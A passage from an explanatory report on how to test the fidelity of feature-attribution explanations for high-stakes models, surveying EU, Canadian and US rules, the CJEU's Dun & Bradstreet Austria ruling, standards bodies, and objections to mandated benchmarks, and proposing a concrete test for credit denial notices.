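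Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use feature attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the numbers. Shanklin and colleagues want authors to justify their choice of fidelity metric as well as report it. A justification helps only if authors write it before they see the results, since someone who has seen the scores can find a good reason for almost any metric.

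The most effective rule would therefore be for researchers to name the claim, the main metric, the reference value and the number of features in advance, ideally in a public record. *AllotNet* did something similar by fixing its pass marks before training. Researchers should then report every metric they ran, including the unfavourable ones, and repeat the main test with at least one other plausible reference value. If the winner changes, they should report this in the paper's summary. Including random attributions and an edge detector takes little extra work and would expose tests like the one the edge detector won.

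Leaderboards enforce some of these rules automatically, but fixed metrics are also easier to optimise for. Shanklin and colleagues describe DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten fidelity metrics to train an explanation method. Good scores on those metrics would show that the training worked, but they would be weaker evidence of fidelity than the same scores from a method that wasn't trained on them. MIB's private test prompts reduce the risk that developers tune a method to particular examples, but developers can still tune it to the metric. To guard against that, a suite would need some undisclosed metrics, and its maintainers would have to replace them once they became public.

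## The proposal to require standard benchmarks in regulated fields

Some researchers and software companies want regulated fields to adopt standard benchmarks for explanations because regulators have to decide whether a lender's or hospital's explanations are accurate enough. That decision requires a single answer, whereas a researcher can run several metrics and report that the results conflict.

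### The case for a mandate

A law may require a firm to explain its model's decisions, but an auditor can't reject a poor explanation unless somebody has defined what counts as a good one. If each firm chooses its own data, metric and settings, nobody can compare their results. A firm can also run several tests and report only the most flattering result.

Suppose an explanation method is no better than random, and a test wrongly passes such a method 5% of the time. A firm that tries 14 versions of the test has a 51% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁴) if the results are independent. Versions of one test usually give related results, so the real chance is lower, but still higher than the 5% an auditor would assume.

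Under the proposal, all regulated fields would share core benchmarks for fidelity and for robustness, which includes stability and resistance to manipulation. Each sector would add its own tests. Medicine might require very detailed explanations, while finance might put more weight on fairness and on records that auditors can follow. The benchmarks could matter even without a new law, because insurers, certification bodies and purchasing departments could ask for the scores before insuring, certifying or buying a system.

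The proposal doesn't specify a metric, a data set or a pass mark. It calls for metrics that nobody can manipulate by adjusting the settings, yet every removal or stability test has settings. A regulator can fix them in advance to stop firms adjusting them, but its choices then affect who passes.

Some advocates also have a commercial interest. Vinay Kumar Sankarapu, who has argued for such benchmarks, is chief executive of Arya.ai, which sells the explanation software AryaXAI. According to siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety*, the product includes the company's own method, DLBacktrace, as well as SHAP, LIME and others, and helps users choose between them. The AryaXAI marketing page *ML Observability* uses loan underwriting as an example. A mandate would probably increase demand for such software, and a company with its own method would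 gain if the official metric favoured that method.

This is a good reason not to let vendors choose the metric, but it doesn't refute the argument. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also lists the lack of universal benchmarks for explanation quality as a challenge for finance.

### What the rules require now

The main rules in Europe and North America leave this gap open. None of the following names a metric for explanations, sets a threshold or prescribes a test:

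| Rule | Applies from | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; August 2028 for products such as medical devices | Organisations that use the system can interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026 | People affected by a decision can learn the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | 2018 | People can learn how an automated decision used their data |
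| Canada's Guideline E-23 for banks and insurers | May 2027 | Explainability suits the model's purpose and its effect on customers |
| US, Canadian and British principles for medical devices | 2024, not binding | Users learn how the device reached its result, where possible |

The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices and models that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 13*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires their operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them. The developer must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions need only describe any features the system has for explaining its output. The developer of a credit model will therefore have to report how accurate its predictions are, but not how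 faithful its explanations are. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explanation methods as a way to meet these requirements.

The EU originally planned to apply these duties to credit models in August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards developers would need. The amending law, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts most high-risk systems already in use on the new start date unless their design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without having to meet Article 13. For medical devices, the European Commission may limit the requirement where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

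The right to an explanation in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* took effect on schedule. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. However, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before then. It is also unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include the features that most influenced a score.

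The clearest European statement about accuracy comes from a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet sent her information, including a score, that suggested she had very good credit, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". A Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

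In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" makes fidelity a requirement. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain the difference. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, and they ruled that a complex formula would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. They said it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

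A statement of that kind is unusually easy to test because it concerns one particular input and so has a known correct answer. The invented lender's model gave an applicant with a bankruptcy and a long loan a 70% risk of default. If the lender says that the risk would have been 16% without the bankruptcy, a tester can enter the changed data and read the score. But the lender could just as truthfully say that the risk would have been 20% with a shorter loan. The test would confirm both statements, and both changes lead to approval, so it doesn't show which statement the applicant should receive.

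Under the judgment, if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority could also use this information to test the explanation, although the judgment does not require it to.

In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) lets each bank or insurer set its own standard. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* allows explainability requirements to vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its potential effect on customers. OSFI expects firms to have each model reviewed by people independent of its developers, who can be the firm's own employees. The review may cover whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI expects firms to define thresholds for problems when they monitor a model, but it doesn't suggest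 a threshold for the fidelity of explanations.

Canadian firms had asked for more guidance. In a letter that OSFI published with the final text of *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle replied that the guideline now discusses explainability at each stage of a model's life. OSFI refused to make exceptions for "black box" models bought from vendors, or to reduce its expectations when a vendor won't share documentation. Metrics that require only running the model would help a bank in that position, because it could test the vendor's explanations without seeing the code.

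US regulators took a similar approach to bank models in 2011 guidance that called for independent validation and for comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes. The guidance predates LIME and SHAP and includes no test for explanations. Regulation B is stricter about the accuracy of reasons for credit denials, but it also lets lenders decide how to check them.

### What standards bodies offer

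A regulator without a test of its own could adopt one from a technical standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

- The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The people who receive these reasons can understand them.
- The reasons correctly reflect how the system reached the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its output.

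NIST's third principle, explanation accuracy, means the same thing as fidelity, but NIST didn't attach a metric or a pass mark to it. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes objectives and approaches for making AI systems explainable, but it doesn't set a test that a system can pass or fail either.

European standards could have more practical effect. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a developer who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers. If such a standard included a fidelity test, developers would have a strong reason to use the test even though the standard would be formally voluntary. But the law firm Cooley notes that key standards were still missing as the original deadline for high-risk systems approached. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that would help developers comply with the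 AI Act and existing product law together, but it contains no provision on fidelity metrics.

In 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors, warned that common explanation methods have serious limitations. It suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. Benchmarks would still be useful under such a policy, because supervisors need to measure both explainability and performance to weigh one against the other.

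### Objections to a common test

A single metric can't serve every purpose. A refused applicant wants to know which factors counted against the application, a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, and a doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model showed that even exact fidelity metrics can each give the best score to a different explanation. A regulator who required one of them everywhere would improve some explanations and make others worse.

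Advocates of benchmarks accept much of this, which is why they propose a common core with additional tests for each sector. But a core metric for fidelity would have the same problem, because different fidelity metrics test different claims. The core would work better if it standardised the procedure and left the claim to each sector. Every provider would have to state the claim its explanations are meant to support and show that they support it better than random explanations do. It would also have to report how often rerunning the software changes the explanations. Regulators in medicine and finance could agree on these requirements without agreeing on how to remove a feature.

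The tests could then vary by sector, depending on what the explanations are for. For chest X-rays, a test might measure whether doctors catch more of a network's errors when they see its heat maps than when they see only its predictions and confidence scores. The results from Chapagai and colleagues suggest that many current heat maps would probably fail such a test. For credit denials, the test could check whether the stated reasons account for the lender's decision, without involving any applicants.

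Another objection is that firms will optimise for any score a regulator requires. A rule that covered both stability and fidelity would stop lenders from giving every applicant the same reasons, but firms could still tune their explanations to the required fidelity metric.

The harm from optimising for a benchmark depends on how closely its score matches the claim being made. If a lender's notice claims that changing the named factors would lower the applicant's risk more than changing any others, and the test measures exactly that, optimising for the test makes the notices more accurate. Even when the test cases are kept private, optimisation is harmful if the score is a proxy for something else, as when a hospital uses agreement with radiologists' outlines as evidence of fidelity.

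Critics also worry that providers will write their own standards, since they have the engineers, data and money to take part in standards committees. Under the AI Act, the developer of a credit model already generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The 2026 amendment gave the EU's AI Office power to order access to AI systems and to appoint independent auditors, but these powers mainly cover general-purpose AI that a developer builds into its own products, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. They don't normally extend to medical devices or banks' credit models.

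Rejecting a common standard wouldn't solve this problem, because each firm would keep choosing its own test in private. A better safeguard is to divide the work. Providers can help draft the test, since they know how the models behave. The regulator should choose the pass mark and the test cases, and an independent body should run the test and publish the results.

It may also be too early for a standard. Haufe and colleagues want formal definitions of what explanations are for before anyone designs tests, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider current fidelity metrics too unreliable for real use. If a standard set in law proved flawed, correcting it could be slow. The amendment to the AI Act took about nine months from proposal to law, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as swift.

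A mandatory test could force firms to keep using a metric that researchers have abandoned. This objection is convincing for language models, because scores for circuits can reverse with the choice of replacement signal and the tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are still new. The objection is weaker for credit models based on tables of data, because US lenders already have a legal duty to give accurate reasons. Without a test, regulators still have to enforce that duty, but with less evidence. They could put the test in guidance or a technical standard, which is easier to revise than a statute.

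### Whether explanations are the right tool

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that firms making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be equivalent to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, as credit records mostly do.

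An interpretable model removes much of the doubt about fidelity, but it doesn't determine what to write in a denial notice. In the earlier example of a simple points system, anyone could read the points for each factor, but the main reason for a denial still depended on the comparison group. A standard reference value would therefore be useful for simple models too.

A mandatory test could also strengthen Rudin's case in practice. At present, a lender can keep a complex model and send out poor explanations. If no explanation method passed the test on that model, the lender would have to develop a better method or switch to a simpler model.

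Sebastian Bordt and his co-authors raised a different problem in 2022. The firm that gives an explanation and the person who receives it often have opposing interests. A lender wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits, while a refused applicant may want grounds for one. Since explanation methods disagree and there is usually no ground truth, the lender can pick a convenient explanation that the applicant can't prove false. Bordt and his co-authors conclude that explanations added after the fact can't provide the transparency lawmakers want in such situations. Providers can also design explanations to mislead an auditor.

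Standard benchmarks address part of this criticism. If the regulator fixes the claim and the reference value, the lender loses much of its freedom to choose a convenient explanation. The lack of ground truth also matters less, because a precise claim about what the model does with certain inputs is either true or false. But the applicant still can't run the test, so someone independent has to run it on the model that made the decisions. In the Austrian case, testing the information the company sent the customer against the score she received would have revealed nothing about the profile behind the refusal.

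For some purposes, regulators don't need explanations. To find out whether a lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances, they can compare the decisions. They can also change the sex recorded in an application and run the model again, although this check alone would miss discrimination through other features. Bordt and his co-authors recommend asking what each legal duty is supposed to achieve and whether another mechanism would achieve it better. Explanations are still necessary in some cases, such as denial notices, where the applicant needs reasons to act on.

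### A test for credit denial notices

US credit denials would be a good place to start. The law already requires accurate reasons, and the FinRegLab study found large differences in fidelity between commercial tools. A regulator could specify the test as follows, although it would need to try out the numbers first:

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Compared with people who only just passed, the stated reasons together account for more of the applicant's extra risk than almost any other set of the same size |
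| Comparison cases | The tester draws 1,000 refused applicants after the lender has frozen its model and explanation software |
| Reference value | The tester uses the values of 50 applicants who only just passed, drawn at random from the previous year |
| Random benchmark | The stated reasons do better than at least 95% of 1,000 random sets of the same size |
| Each reason | Changing it lowers the predicted risk, either alone or after all the other reasons |
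| Stability | The software gives the same set of reasons in at least 19 of 20 runs |
| Pass mark | At least 90% of the notices meet all these conditions |
| Tester | A government examiner, or a laboratory that the regulator selects and pays |

The tester starts from the printed notice, so the test also covers the translation of features into standard phrases. Before the test, the lender files a list of the features each standard phrase covers. Closely related features form one factor, as in the Wells Fargo procedure. The tester also changes these features together, which reduces impossible combinations of values.

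Let *x* be the refused applicant, *N* the set of factors in the notice and *r* one of the 50 comparison applicants. The tester copies the values of the named factors from *r* into *x*, runs the model again, and averages the fall in the score *f* over all 50:

$$D(N)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{r}\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{N\leftarrow r})\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the log-odds of default. A larger *D* means the named factors account for more of the applicant's extra risk. The tester calculates *D* for the notice and for each random set, which takes about 50 million predictions for 1,000 applicants. That is practical for most credit models, but it could require a very large amount of computation for a large language model.

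The earlier case of interacting factors, in which a short credit history and high credit use raised the risk only in combination, shows how much the definition of the claim matters. These are the results for every possible pair of reasons:

| Reasons in the notice | *D* |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and either interacting factor | 7 |
| Recent inquiries and either interacting factor | 6.5 |
| Missed payments and recent inquiries | 5.5 |
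| Both interacting factors | 4 |

Each of the first two rows covers two pairs. A lender that selects reasons by Shapley share would name missed payments and recent inquiries, a pair that does worse than four of the other five. A random pair would average 6.1, so the test would rank a correctly calculated Shapley notice below a random one.

The Shapley values can still be correct, because they measure something different from *D*. *D* measures what happens when the named factors change together, which suits a notice meant to show applicants where they fell short. Regulation B doesn't require this reading, so the regulator would have to adopt it openly and explain why. If the regulator preferred the Shapley reading, it would need a different test.

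The separate check on each reason prevents a lender from adding a meaningless fourth reason to three strong ones. The tester changes each named factor twice, once with the other named factors unchanged and once after replacing them all. At least one of these changes must lower the average risk. The check accepts factors that matter only in combination and factors that duplicate one another's effect. It rejects a bankruptcy report that the model never uses and a long credit history that counted in the applicant's favour.

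The stability condition applies only to repeated runs on the same applicant and model, because the correct reasons for similar applicants may differ. The tester must control the random draws, since a lender could otherwise make an unstable method look stable by using the same draw every time. The 90% pass mark allows for some applicants with two almost equally important factors. With 1,000 applicants, an observed pass rate of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

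The result may still depend on the reference value. The tester should repeat the calculation using, for each applicant, the 50 most similar people among those who only just passed, and publish both results. If a lender passes with one group and fails with the other, its notices are accurate only for a particular comparison, and the regulator has to decide whether that is good enough.

The lender doesn't have to publish its formula, but it must let the tester run the model and the explanation software on any input. The tester also needs to confirm that the frozen model is the one the lender used to refuse the applicants, which it can do by comparing the model's scores with those recorded at the time. Lenders could fund the tests through a general levy, so that no laboratory would depend for its next contract on the lender it is testing.
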